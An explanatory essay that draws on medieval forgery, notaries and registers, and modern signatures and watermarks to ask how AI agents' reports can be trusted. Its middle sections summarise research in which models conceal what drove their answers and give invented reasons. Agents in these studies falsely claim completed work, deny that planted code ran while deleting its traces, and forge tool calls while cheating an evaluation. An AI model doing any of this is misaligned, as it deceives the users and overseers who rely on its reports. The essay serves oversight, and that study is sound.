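Writers of fiction soon showed that the experimenters' manner was not very hard to imitate. In Thomas Shadwell's comedy *The Virtuoso* (1676), Sir Nicholas Gimcrack keeps a vault of bottled air from around England, each bottle supposedly of a different weight, and says he can read by the light of rotten wood and putrid flesh. The bottled air is a joke, but Boyle had published observations on flesh that glowed. According to Chico's *The Experimental Imagination*, Hooke came home from the play furious, sure that he was its target, and wrote in his diary that "People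 almost pointed". Shapin thinks the target was Boyle. Whichever man Shadwell meant, he had picked up enough of the experimenters' manner for the audience to recognise it.

Daniel Defoe used the technique to make his fiction believable. The title page of *Robinson Crusoe* (1719) names Crusoe as the author, and the book is full of inventories, dates and failed attempts to make pots. *A Journal of the Plague Year* (1722) is presented as the memoir of a London saddler, "H. F.", who stayed in the city through the epidemic of 1665, when Defoe was about five. Many early readers took it for a real memoir, partly because much of it was accurate. Defoe copied the weekly burial figures from the official bills of mortality and put his narrator in real streets. Readers who checked these details would have found them correct, and might then have trusted the conversations and private fears that nobody could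 check.

A language model can reproduce all of Boyle's techniques within seconds, including the measurements, the candid failure and the "perhaps" in front of the cause, whether or not anything happened. Detail in AI text is therefore very weak evidence of honesty, but it does provide specific claims to check. If an agent reports running a certain command on a certain file at 14:05, someone could find out whether it did, while "I tested it thoroughly" is nearly impossible to disprove. This helps only if someone checks the claims that matter, since the easily checked ones may be true even in an invented account, as Defoe's burial figures were.

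### Whether a reasoning trace shows what drove the answer

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, seems to let readers watch the witness think, which no human witness could offer. Researchers call a trace faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer.

They usually test this by planting a hint. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint said that a Stanford professor favoured the answer, and another that it came from unauthorised access to the answer key. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably influenced it, and an AI judge checked whether the trace acknowledged this. Models switched in 10,276 of 41,832 runs. The traces acknowledged the hint in 70% of the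 switches the judge assessed, but the rate ranged from 40% for one model to 90% for another. Among the types of hint, the rate was lowest, at 36%, when the hint was that the model itself had given that answer before.

These percentages depend heavily on the method. An earlier study found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young found 75% for DeepSeek-R1, perhaps because his hints were blunter, and a second way of scoring his data raised the overall rate from 70% to 83%. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman, 2025) found that models mention hints much more often when given more room to write, in up to 90% of cases in some settings. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary prompts with no planted hints, though at fairly low rates.

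The final answer is a much worse guide than the trace. In a rough keyword count, Young found some mention of the hint in about 87% of traces but only 29% of final answers. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, mentioned it in 93% of its traces and never in an answer. Developers often hide traces, so many users can read only the final answer.

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three models to list the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and Einstein almost always appeared. They then inserted a line at the start of the reasoning trace, as if the model had written it, saying that it must avoid Einstein because he was human and it hated humans. Across 50 questions of this type, such insertions cut the share of lists containing the expected item from over 99% to between 8% and 26%, so the content of a trace can affect the answer. But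 when the researchers asked why Einstein was missing, the models gave the planted reason in only 1% to 18% of cases. More often they gave a more acceptable reason, such as wanting a diversity of fields. When the planted reasons were milder, the models disclosed them in 14% to 71% of cases. Because the researchers planted the reasons, the experiment doesn't measure how often models have something to hide, but it does show that asking a model to explain itself afterwards is a poor way to find out.

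A reasoning trace can also continue after the model has settled on an answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) looked for the point at which a model's internal state had already settled, across nine models and seven sets of problems. The most common mismatch it found was a model that kept "reasoning" past that point.

The best case for reading traces treats them as scratchpads rather than narratives. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, makes this case in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (August 2025). A model may leave out an easy step, but it cannot do a long calculation without writing some of it down. METR gave models mathematics problems that were too hard for them, along with a clue to the answer, so that a correct answer meant the model had used the clue. It examined 21,272 runs in which the clue was too complicated to use without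 written working. In only three did the trace plausibly contain neither the working nor a mention of the clue.

*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) tested a similar idea on 11 models. All of them followed simple hints, often without saying so. GPT-5.5 did this the most, choosing the hinted answer without mentioning the hint 38 percentage points more often than it chose that answer with no hint. When decoding the hint required arithmetic, this gap fell close to zero for most models.

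This is a new form of the condition that Boyle's readers relied on. A trace is good evidence when leaving something out would prevent the model from reaching its answer, but weak evidence about a simple preference or a quick decision to cut a corner. Dhoot and colleagues found that models often wrote out hints they could have decoded silently, but warn that this openness might disappear if developers trained models against a system that reads their traces.

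METR also built a detector, another AI model that read the trace and judged whether the solver had used a clue. It caught 99.3% of the cases and cleared 96.2% of the honest solutions, which gives a flag a likelihood ratio of about 26. That is strong evidence, but if only one answer in a thousand involved hidden reasoning, only about 2.5% of flags would be correct. Results from one task also may not carry over to others. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), a monitor for reasoning about security flaws was given the reference answer and still did no better than always guessing the more common outcome.

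### Agents that report work they did not do

Most people who delegate work to an agent read its final message and never open the record of what it did. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) took 435 such messages from real conversations between programmers and coding agents and compared each with the record of the agent's work. In 162 of them (37%), at least one claim was false or went beyond what the record supported.

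Few of these agents had made up their work from nothing. Yang and colleagues separately sorted 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected when users challenged them, and 69% overstated what some real piece of work had achieved:

| Agent's report | What really happened | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Done" | The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests and uploaded the result | It uploaded to the wrong repository, so the user's request was still unmet |
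| "deployed and healthy" | The live service was healthy | It was still running the old version |
| "All clean" | A code checker ran on 236 files | The agent had kept only a summary line, which can appear even when there are errors |
| To-do items went from 6 to 14 | The agent created four new items | The total was 10 |

A busy reader looking for supporting evidence would have found some in every row. Sorting out a challenged claim took the user about four more messages on average.

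In a controlled test for *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files, such as the code of a payments service or a collection of mathematical proofs, and recorded which files each agent opened. They scored generously, counting a file as opened if the agent saw a single distinctive line, and all the files fitted within what the models could read at once. Even so, the agents left at least one file unopened in 774 of 1,140 runs (68%). In 53% of those incomplete runs the agent claimed a complete review, and in another 28% it didn't mention the gap.

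An agent's claim to have read every file was weak evidence that it had. Agents opened every file in 366 runs (32%). Even if all of those runs ended with a claim to have read everything, there were also 409 false claims, so a reader should have been at most 47% confident that such a claim was true. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, while agents that opened every file missed 32%. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so the rates will be lower for easy work.

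Their suggested explanation is that doing a long task takes far more effort than claiming to have done it, and training may reward the claim alone if whoever grades the result cannot tell whether the work was done. They have not tested this, though they note that OpenAI blamed false claims by its o3 model on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful.

Other researchers have found the same behaviour in different settings. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classified 679 user complaints, about 10% of the total, as misreported actions. In one, an agent said it had updated 15 files when it had updated 14. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites a benchmark of AI research agents in which about 80% of the inspected cases contained fabricated or invalid experimental results.

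### Logs and files that others can rerun

Smyth and colleagues could catch the false claims because they did not depend on the agent's account. They had a log, a record that software outside the model makes as each action happens. An agent in effect writes its final message to sound like a report of a finished job, while logging software records each action the same way whether the job went well or badly.

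The difference matters most when an agent has changed the evidence. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) planted code in a file that a program would load by mistake in place of another with the same name. Thirteen of the agents' final reports mentioned the problem, but three of those denied that the planted code had run. Independent logs showed that in those three cases it had run 2, 6 and 19 times. In some trials the agent had also deleted or overwritten the file that the code left behind, so an inspector who looked only at the computer's final state could have missed that the code had run, while the log still contained the earlier events.

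A log protects the reader only if the agent cannot write to it. A transcript that the agent can alter is closer to a narrative than to a log. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's investigation of a 2026 incident in which agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on an evaluation. Some of the agents expected a grader to read their transcripts and experimented with tampering. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear signs of forged tool calls, which recorded actions that had not taken place as shown.

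Logs are also long and need interpretation. The log behind "All clean" would correctly show that the checker ran, and a hurried reader might draw the same wrong conclusion as the agent. Yang and colleagues built an AI detector that compares each claim in a report with the record. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. A model given the same record but only a general request to look for false claims found 60%. The difference suggests that narrow questions work better, such as which version a test covered or where a change ended up.

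The strongest evidence an agent can provide is a set of files that someone else can run. If it says that a program passes its tests, another person or machine can rerun them on a clean computer. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) checks agents' claims against this kind of independent regrading, because AI judges that only read the claims are unreliable at spotting false ones. Boyle hoped his readers would repeat his experiments from his instructions, and rerunning software is much easier than rebuilding an air-pump. But the rerun has to test what the agent claimed. One agent in the study by Yang and colleagues had checked that a plugin started up by connecting it to a stand-in for the real service. That test would pass on every rerun, yet the plugin froze when the user tried it. Some actions, such as sending an email or making a payment, cannot be checked by rerunning them, because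 that would only send a second email or make a second payment. For these, the best evidence is a log that the agent could not alter.

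## Notaries, seals and public registers

English monasteries in the 12th century proved their rights to land with charters that they stored, and often drafted, themselves. Many of the surviving charters are forgeries. In 1238 an archdeacon, Simon of Langton, told the pope that the church of Canterbury practised every sort of forgery. Unlike honour, which had been a reason to trust a person, seals, notaries and public registers gave people reasons to trust a document even when they did not trust whoever produced it.

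### Forgers who believed their own claims

Clanchy, in *Tenacious Letters*, argues that many of the forgers were sincere. In the 11th century an English landowner usually gave land away in a ceremony before witnesses, handing over an object such as a knife, a cup or a sword. If anyone wrote a charter, it was an afterthought, and it often lacked the date, the place and the scribe's name. Royal courts later insisted on written proof in precise terms. A monastery might then have a good claim to a manor, but its only evidence might be a broken knife or a charter too vague to mention the right in dispute. So the monks wrote the charter they thought the donor had meant to give them. Their opponents called this forgery, but Clanchy thinks that to the monks it was "a form of modernization and conservation". If he is right, many forged charters correctly recorded who owned the land, despite giving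 a false author and date.

*The evolution of forgery in the twelfth century* accepts this account for ancient houses such as St Albans and Glastonbury, but finds it does not fit a sample of Augustinian priories in southern England. Many of these priories were too new to have a distant past to restate, yet they also forged documents. They rewrote events only a few years old, sometimes naming people who were still alive, and their rivals responded with forgeries of their own.

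Breamore Priory in Hampshire, a small, poor house dating from the 1130s, did this repeatedly. Its canons forged a charter in which Henry I confirmed their right to a list of properties, nearly all of which somebody else also claimed. They seem to have offered it to Henry II as a draft for a confirmation of his own, and he gave them one. His scribes kept much of the wording but left out a promise to confirm anything the canons might acquire in future. Genuine charters of Henry I never contain such a promise, but finding one here did not lead the scribes to reject the rest. Breamore now had a genuine, unaltered royal charter, but because it was based on a forged one, it was no better evidence of the canons' right to the land than the forgery was.

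One of the properties was the church at Whitsbury. Its owner had apparently promised it to Breamore, but then he became a monk at Reading Abbey and gave it to Reading instead. In 1164 Henry II asked the abbot of Reading to let Breamore have the church in return for five pounds of incense a year. Reading may have doctored a charter of its own during the quarrel.

At Sopley, a knight called Orricus told the bishop of Winchester that he was the patron of the church and wanted Breamore to have it. The bishop believed him and issued a genuine charter. Christchurch Priory then proved that the church belonged to it, and the bishop admitted that he had acted "through ignorance of the relevant facts". Breamore still got forty pounds of wax a year in the final settlement. It also gave up a claim to land at Stanpit in exchange for a pension of six marks, after Christchurch had forged charters from two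 kings. Breamore won none of these disputes in court, but it came away with a church, the wax and the pension. When both sides could produce charters, a charter was poor evidence of who was right but useful for bargaining.

No one identified the Henry I charter as a forgery in print until 2020. The best evidence is the handwriting, which looks like an awkward imitation of a royal scribe's. The capital M in one witness's name has strokes that hang well below the line, which royal scribes rarely allowed. Scholars have had a systematic method for such comparisons only since 1681, according to Gallo (2024), in *Diplomatics*. That year Jean Mabillon, a French Benedictine, published rules for testing a document's script, materials and wording against the habits of its supposed time and place. Medieval courts argued about authenticity but had no such method.

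### Seals, witness lists and deeds in two parts

Anyone who could write could copy the words of a charter, so people attached wax seals, which were harder to copy. Each seal was stamped with its owner's die, and a forger without the die had to cut a false one or take a real seal from another document. In England seals spread from princes and barons in the 12th century to burgesses and even peasants in the 13th.

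A seal did not stop its owner from lying. In the early 1170s the prior of Buckland in Somerset killed the priory's steward, and the king could probably have claimed the priory's land as a result. The founder, William of Earley, seems to have replaced his original charter with one in which he gave the land to his uncle, an archdeacon, who was to set up a religious house there at some future date. *The evolution of forgery in the twelfth century* calls the document a "self-forgery". William could put his own seal on it, so inspecting the wax would not have exposed him.

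Many people trusted living witnesses more than any document. In a dispute at Canterbury in 1102, one side argued that the word of three bishops outweighed the pope's letters, which it called only "sheepskins blackened with ink and weighted with a little lump of lead". Charters therefore named the people who had watched the ceremony. While those witnesses lived, a court could ask them whether the ceremony had taken place, so inventing one was risky. This protection faded as the witnesses died, and a forger could always copy a plausible witness list from another charter. The Breamore forgery, for example, included a plausible list.

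The writer of a deed could also act as one of its witnesses. In Hainaut, in the Low Countries, the count's vassals could witness private deeds, and some of them were also the clerks who wrote them. Van der Schueren, in *Des clercs qui se mesleront de faire lettres et obligations*, quotes a rule of 1410 that voided a deed witnessed by its own writer unless two other vassals had also witnessed it.

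The two-part deed, or chirograph, made alterations detectable. A scribe wrote the same text twice on one sheet, with letters of the alphabet between the copies, and then cut through the letters, often along a wavy or toothed line (hence "indenture"). Each side took one part. If the buyer changed "six acres" to "sixteen", the text would no longer match the seller's part, and if he substituted a new document, it would not fit the cut. But this check was impossible if one part was lost, and it could not detect a false statement that both sides had agreed to write.

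### What an Italian notary did

In much of Italy, people who wanted a reliable deed went to a notary, a trained professional who belonged to neither side. Giovanna Morelli explains in *I Memoriali del Comune di Bologna*, a collection edited by Giansante, that a notary in Bologna had to study for at least three years, two on grammar with some Roman law and one on notarial practice. The city had examined candidates since 1219. The examiners included professors of law, and the city entered those who passed on an official roll.

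The notary first had to confirm that the people before him were who they claimed to be. Rolandino, the leading teacher of notaries in 13th-century Bologna, told his readers never to write a will for a stranger unless some of the witnesses knew him, because he had heard of notaries whom impostors had shamefully fooled. *The Life in the Scroll* (Bassani, 2022) describes Rolandino's other instructions for a sickbed. The notary should open the window or light a candle, sit the patient up if possible, and have him speak a few words so that the witnesses could see he was in his right mind. Roman law required seven witnesses for a will, and Rolandino advised bringing more in case one was later unavailable.

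Next the notary wrote a short entry in his own book, giving the substance of the agreement without the legal formulas. From the 1220s Bologna required him to read the text of any contract above 25 lire aloud, first to the parties and then to the witnesses. They could then object if he had misunderstood them or added something without their agreement. Some notaries took this step very seriously. One, named Tealdo, refused to attest a will because the dying client had lost the ability to speak before Tealdo could read it back. But the jurist Odofredo, who died in 1265, complained that many notaries wrote nothing down at the time and composed the document later from memory, adding and leaving out whatever they liked.

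The notary then wrote out the full instrument if the clients wanted one. It gave the year, the day, the place, the witnesses and his own name, and ended with his sign, an elaborate drawing that was different for every notary. Clients often skipped this step to save on parchment and fees, and relied on the entry in the notary's book.

A notary who forged a document could lose a hand under Bologna's statutes. Under Frederick II's laws for Sicily, the penalty was beheading. Bologna's society of notaries permanently struck forgers off its roll, which ended their careers. In 1298 the city's chief magistrate investigated a notary called Rodolfo, who had allegedly recorded a seller as present at a property sale in which the man had taken no part.

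In return, the notary's document had public faith, or *fides publica*, so it counted as proof without further witnesses. Anyone who disputed it had to show that it was false. This saved courts a great deal of work, since they no longer had to find the people who had been in the room. It also made a dishonest notary more dangerous than a dishonest merchant, because courts believed the notary by default. About 600 notaries were active in Bologna in the 1260s, and the city found it hard to supervise them.

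### Bologna's registers

In 1265, while two factions were fighting in the streets of Bologna, the city gave emergency powers to Loderingo degli Andalò and Catalano di Guido, two members of a religious order of knights, one from each faction. The office they founded lasted until the 15th century. In Morelli's account, they saw fraud as a threat to public order. People forgot what they had agreed, careless or crooked notaries changed documents, and the resulting lawsuits could turn into vendettas. Notaries also owned their books, and no law required anyone to preserve them, so a client who had not paid for a full formal document might lose the only proof of an agreement.

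Most contracts, settlements and receipts worth more than 20 lire now had to go into a public register, the *Memoriali*. Twenty lire would buy a pair of plough oxen, so the rule also covered people who were far from rich. The parties had to go to a city registrar by the day after they made the agreement, or within three days if that was a Saturday or a holiday. The registrars, one for each quarter of the city, were also notaries, but the city chose and paid them, and they served for only six months. They sat in the city's palace and at the money-changers' exchange, and on Saturdays they took a table to the market for people from the countryside. They wrote down the date, the place, the witnesses, the original notary, the object of the contract and its value.

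A contract that was not in the register was void, even between the people who had made it. This gave the buyer every reason to make sure the entry existed, whereas an ordinary archive is useful only if someone thinks to look in it.

False entries were hard to add later. The registrars wrote entries in order, day by day, on numbered pages, and crossed out any space they left blank. Some filled the gaps with poems, including the earliest surviving copy of a poem by Dante, and scholars disagree about whether they did this to keep out forgers or to preserve the verse. At the end of his term, each registrar made two copies, one for the Dominicans and one for the Franciscans, while the city kept the original. If the versions disagreed, the friars' copies prevailed, so a forger gained very little by bribing a clerk at the city archive to alter the original.

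The historian Giorgio Tamba, whom Morelli quotes, identified the main weakness. The register tended to stop people from bringing deeds to court for acts that had never taken place, but it could not prevent them from falsifying the deeds of real ones. An entry was only a summary, so it could expose a change only to something that the registrar had written down:

| False document | What the register of 1265 would show |
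|---|---|
| A deed for a sale that never happened, written ten years later | No entry on that date, so the deed is void |
| A real sale for 30 lire, altered to 80 | The entry gives 30 |
| A real sale, with a clause added that lets the seller buy the land back first | Nothing, because early entries left out such clauses |
| A real will, altered to name a different heir | Usually nothing, because the entry recorded only that the will existed |
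| A loan of 80 lire that both parties declare as 100 | Nothing, because the entry also gives 100 |

At first the registrars also had to rely on what the parties told them, since nobody had to bring a document. Reforms that began in 1285 and were included in the statutes of 1288 required the original notary to attend or, if he could not, to give the parties his written note. The registrars also began to copy in more of the legal clauses, though no law required it, which Morelli attributes to their growing experience. For wills, a second set of rules in June 1265 had allowed a few more details, and from 1290 the entries had to name the heirs. The city had paid the registrars' salaries, but under the reforms the parties paid a fee in proportion to the value of the contract.

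### Hungary's places of authentication

Hungary gave similar work to the Church. From the late 12th century until 1874, cathedral chapters and monasteries served as "places of authentication", where people declared a sale, a mortgage or a will and left with a sealed charter. Kőfalvi, in *Places of Authentication (loca credibilia)*, counts nearly eighty in the Middle Ages. They issued almost 99,000 of the roughly 301,000 charters that survive from before 1526. Early on they used the two-part deed and kept one part, and later they kept copies or registers. An officer of the house, usually the lector, read over each charter before another officer applied the seal.

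Hungarian chapters and monasteries also sent members to watch when a royal official inspected a boundary or put a new owner in possession of an estate. The member reported back, and his house issued a charter based on his report. A law of 1231 had ordered churchmen to accompany bailiffs in this way to prevent abuses. The charter rested on the word of someone who had been there and did not work for either side, whereas a registrar in Bologna could vouch only for what people had told him.

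The system depended on the houses being independent, but some small monasteries answered to a local lord, and in 1351 King Louis the Great provided for a review of their right to use a seal. The houses generally avoided issuing charters about their own property, to prevent accusations of bias. As a further precaution, the authorities sometimes sent the same case to several houses. Fees may also have been a temptation, especially for the poorer monasteries, which needed the income more than the cathedral clergy did and were issuing most of the charters by the late 15th century.

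### Whether there was less fraud, and what it cost

The best test would be to compare the number of forged deeds in Bologna before and after 1265, but neither Morelli nor her fellow essayist Diana Tura gives such a count. Even if they did, a rise in cases might mean only that the register had made forgeries easier to catch. The roll of notaries lists many expulsions for forgery, so the threat of losing a hand did not stop forgery altogether.

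The case that registration reduced fraud therefore rests mostly on how registration worked. A forger who invented an old sale needed a matching entry in three separate sets of books, which very likely deterred some forgers. People also seem to have taken the registers seriously. The judge Alberto da Gandino, who knew Bologna's courts well, concluded in the late 13th century that a deed missing from the register was void. When the Ottomans left Hungary at the end of the 17th century, landowners relied on the surviving archives of the places of authentication to prove what their families had owned. This is good evidence that the archives preserved claims, but not that the claims were honest when they were recorded.

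The register was far from complete. Tamba compared it with one notary's surviving book from the 1260s and found that only a quarter to a third of the acts in the book had been registered. Some of the omissions may have been legal, since small contracts, farm tenancies and apprenticeships were exempt.

Registration took considerable work. Morelli puts a typical year at about 20,000 entries. Four registrars working 300 days a year would each have had to write about 17 a day, and copy them out twice for the friars. The city later dropped the copying. Honest buyers also ran a new risk, because they could lose a genuine purchase if they missed the deadline. The work and risk made sense for a contract worth a pair of oxen but much less for a sack of grain, which is presumably why there was a threshold.

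### Promises, reports and AI agents

Notaries and registers established where a document came from, when it was made and, increasingly, that nobody had altered it. A contract needs little more than this, because its words create the obligation and there is seldom a separate question of whether they are true. If Pietro promises before a notary to pay Marco 50 lire, he owes Marco 50 lire, so a reliable record of the promise is also a reliable record of the debt.

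Notarizing a report did not show that it was true. If the merchant's agent in Alexandria had declared his invented storm before a notary, even a flawless notarial document would have proved only that he said so on that day. Contracts had the same problem when they described something that had already happened, such as a payment. Because the Church condemned lending at interest, a lender could hide the interest by handing over 80 lire and having the borrower acknowledge 100. Bassani mentions trials at Asti over contracts that hid interest.

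The same distinction applies to the records AI agents leave. A user's instruction, a manager's approval and an order placed with a supplier are like Pietro's promise, and a secure register of them settles most of what anyone would want to know. "All tests pass" is like the report of the storm, because a register can show that the agent made the claim but not that the claim is true. Digital signatures can now serve as seals at almost no cost, but they have the same limit.

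Bologna's rule that unregistered acts were void would carry over well to AI agents. A bank could refuse an agent's payment, or a software repository could reject its changes, unless a separate system had already recorded the request. Everything the agent did through that channel would then be in the register. As with any log, the entry has to come from software outside the agent, which would play the role of the Hungarian canon who went along to watch. A register that stored the agent's own description would be like Bologna's before the reforms.

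Computers have removed the limit of 17 entries a day, but careful checking still takes as much human attention as it did. Much of the notary's value lay in what he did before he wrote anything, such as checking who was in the room, reading the text back and refusing to go on if nobody could confirm it. A person who clicks to approve an agent's plan without reading it omits the kind of check that Tealdo insisted on. When there are many actions to approve, people have time to check only the most important ones that carefully.

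When notaries questioned witnesses for a court, they tried to get at the truth mainly by asking "How do you know?" In a case at Savona between 1203 and 1206, the notary Martino asked this of a man who had sworn to tell what he knew about some stolen animals. The man replied that he would not lie, and that he had not seen the accused driving the animals away and knew only what people in the village were saying. A register of AI reports could likewise require an agent to state, for every important claim, whether it had run the program, read the file or only inferred the result. Anyone could then check the answer against the log.

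## Digital signatures, content labels and watermarks

A digital signature on a file shows who issued it and whether anyone has changed it since, much as a notary's sign and the city register did for a deed in Bologna. AI companies also hide watermarks, which are faint statistical patterns, in the text and images their models produce, and EU law began to require such marking on 2 August 2026. Both methods are far harder to cheat than wax and parchment were, but they can show only where content came from and whether it has been altered, not whether it is true.

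### Hashes, signatures, certificates and public logs

A hash is a number of fixed length that a program calculates from a file. The common SHA-256 method produces a hash of 256 binary digits. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single pixel in a picture changes about half the digits, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. If a photographer reads out a picture's hash over the phone, an editor can compute the hash of the copy that arrived and check whether it is the same picture.

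Anyone who can alter the picture in transit can usually replace a hash sent along with it, so the sender signs the hash. The sender's software holds two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it shares with everyone. It uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature was made from that hash with the matching private key. Unlike a medieval seal, which a forger could take off one charter and attach to another, a digital signature is valid only for the file it was made for.

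A public key is a number, so the reader needs to know whose it is. A certificate is a signed statement that links a key to a name, and a certificate authority issues it after checking the holder. Web browsers come with a list of authorities they accept. The authorities are the weak point. In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued false certificates for Google's sites, which someone then used to intercept the traffic of people in Iran.

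Several browser makers now require certificate authorities to enter new certificates in append-only public logs. A log's operator hashes every entry, then hashes the results together in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single number, the root, represents the whole log. The operator then signs and publishes the root. If the operator later changes or deletes an entry, the new log will not be consistent with the old root, and anyone who kept that root can prove it. Showing that one entry is in a log of a million takes only about 20 hashes, one for each round of pairing. A false certificate can still get into the log, but Google, for example, can search for certificates in its own name that it never requested. Readers have to compare roots, because a dishonest operator could show them different logs.

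### One photograph from camera to news site

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard that uses hashes, signatures and certificates to record a file's provenance, meaning where it came from and what people did to it. C2PA calls this record a Content Credential.

Suppose a photojournalist photographs a flooded street with a camera that supports the standard. The camera writes a set of statements about the picture. C2PA (2025) requires two: a list of actions, such as "created", and a hash that ties the record to the pixels. The camera signs the set with its own key. If the camera is online, it also gets a timestamp from a trusted outside service. If not, someone can add one later, provided the camera's certificate has not expired.

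A photo editor then crops the picture, which changes the pixels, so the camera's hash no longer matches. The editing program therefore checks the camera's record first, notes the result, and signs a new record that contains the old one. The news site's publishing system does the same.

| Step | What the signature covers | What a reader of the news site can check |
|---|---|---|
| The camera takes the picture | Hash of the original pixels, the action "created", the time | The camera's signature on its record, but not the original pixels, which the published file leaves out |
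| An editing program crops it | Hash of the cropped picture, the list of edits, the result of checking the camera's record | That this program reported these edits and found the camera's record valid |
| The news site publishes it | Hash of the published file, together with the earlier records | That nobody has changed the file since, and that the signer is on C2PA's list of trusted issuers |

The reader is therefore relying mostly on the last signer. If the editor had cropped the picture in an old program that ignores credentials, the record would have a gap, and the news site would implicitly vouch for the crop by signing afterwards. The core standard also identifies the device or program that signed and leaves people's names to optional extensions, partly to protect those people. In one of C2PA's examples, a human rights group removes details about the person who filmed police violence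 before passing the footage on.

None of this shows whether the caption names the right street. C2PA acknowledges that "provenance information alone cannot tell you whether the digital content is true".

The record is also easy to lose, because a screenshot doesn't include it. C2PA's remedy is to add an invisible watermark to the picture or store the picture's fingerprint, so that software can find a stored copy of the record online.

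### How a watermark gets into text and images

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and often has several good candidates for the next one. *How Claude's text watermark works* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the example of "The weather today was cold and", where "overcast" and "grey" would both fit. Normally a random number determines the choice. Watermarking replaces it with a number computed from a secret key and the preceding few words. The choice still looks random to a reader, but anyone with the key can recompute the number.

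Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses a version of SynthID-Text, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2024. In a simplified form of the method, the key assigns every possible word a 0 or a 1, as unpredictably as a coin toss, with a new assignment at each position in the text. The model draws two candidate words, with likelier words drawn more often, and uses the one with the 1. If both have the same value, it picks either.

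When the two candidates are different words, the winner has a 1 three times out of four. When they are the same word, the chance is one half. If "overcast" and "grey" are each 50% likely, the two draws differ half the time, and the chosen word has a 1 in 62.5% of cases. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the model will draw "Mathematica" twice, so the text carries no mark at that point. This is why factual passages and computer code carry a weaker watermark than conversational prose.

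To look for the mark, the detector averages the 0s and 1s across the text. In unmarked writing the average should be close to one half. Blopig's *Claude now watermarks its text* gives the test statistic:

z = (average − ½) ÷ √(1 / 4mn)

Here n is the number of tokens and m is the number of contests per token, which is 1 in the simplified form and higher in practice. A larger z means the text is more likely to be watermarked.

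Editing damages a watermark beyond the words that are changed. If each word's value depends on the four words before it, replacing one word spoils the values for that word and the next four. Replacing every tenth word therefore spoils half the values. The figures below assume that four words in ten were an even choice between two, which gives an average value of 0.55 before editing.

| Text | Average | z | Unmarked text scoring as high |
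|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens, unedited | 0.55 | 3.2 | about 1 in 1,300 |
| 200 tokens, unedited | 0.55 | 1.4 | about 1 in 13 |
| 1,000 tokens, every tenth word replaced | 0.525 | 1.6 | about 1 in 18 |
| 4,000 tokens, every tenth word replaced | 0.525 | 3.2 | about 1 in 1,300 |

If the signal is halved, the detector needs four times as much text. Running more contests per token would improve the results in every row, but length and editing would still affect detection in the same way. The operator has to choose the threshold for flagging text. Even at the strict threshold in the first row, a newspaper that tested 100,000 letters written by human readers would wrongly flag nearly 80.

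A simple image watermark uses the same statistical idea. Software takes a picture with a million brightness values on a scale from 0 to 255 and adds or subtracts 1 from each according to a secret pattern, a change too small to see. To find the mark, it multiplies each value's distance from the picture's average by +1 or −1, following the pattern, and adds up the results. In an unmarked picture whose values typically lie about 50 from the average, the total will usually be within about 50,000 of zero. In a marked picture, it will be around a million. But resizing or cropping moves the pixels out of line with the pattern, so modern systems use one neural network trained to place a mark and another trained to find it after such changes.

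Anthropic warns that a detected watermark does not show whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it, and a translation by Claude carries the mark even if a person wrote the original. If Claude only lightly proofreads a text, it may make too few choices of its own for the mark to be detected. A complete rewrite removes the mark, and Claude's detector will miss text from other companies' models because they use a different key or method.

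### Marking the synthetic or vouching for the genuine

A watermark marks a picture as synthetic and a camera's credential marks it as genuine, so a forger wants to remove watermarks and obtain credentials. Removing a watermark may take only a paraphrase or a different model, but obtaining a credential requires getting hold of a key or getting a device that has one to sign a fake.

How much a watermark check reveals depends on who made the image. Suppose that 90% of AI images carry a detectable mark, and that the detector wrongly finds one in 0.1% of genuine photographs. Finding a mark then raises the odds that an image is synthetic by a factor of 900, and finding none lowers the probability from 50% to about 9%. But people who intend to deceive will choose tools that add no mark. If only 5% of their images carry one, finding none lowers the probability from 50% to just 49%. Watermarks are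 good at identifying AI images that nobody is trying to disguise, which is useful for sorting search results or training data, but a missing watermark is almost no evidence that a picture from someone with a motive to lie is genuine.

### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the EU AI Act divides the duty to label AI output between providers, who build AI systems, and deployers, who put the output before the public. Providers must mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that machines can detect. Deployers must visibly disclose deepfakes and AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest.

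The duties took effect on 2 August 2026. The European Union gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add marks, a grace period that has just ended, but gave deployers no extension. Content in circulation before August needs no mark, though the European Commission recommends adding one where feasible, according to the law firm Cobalt. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Outside Europe, China has required both visible labels and marks in metadata since September 2025.

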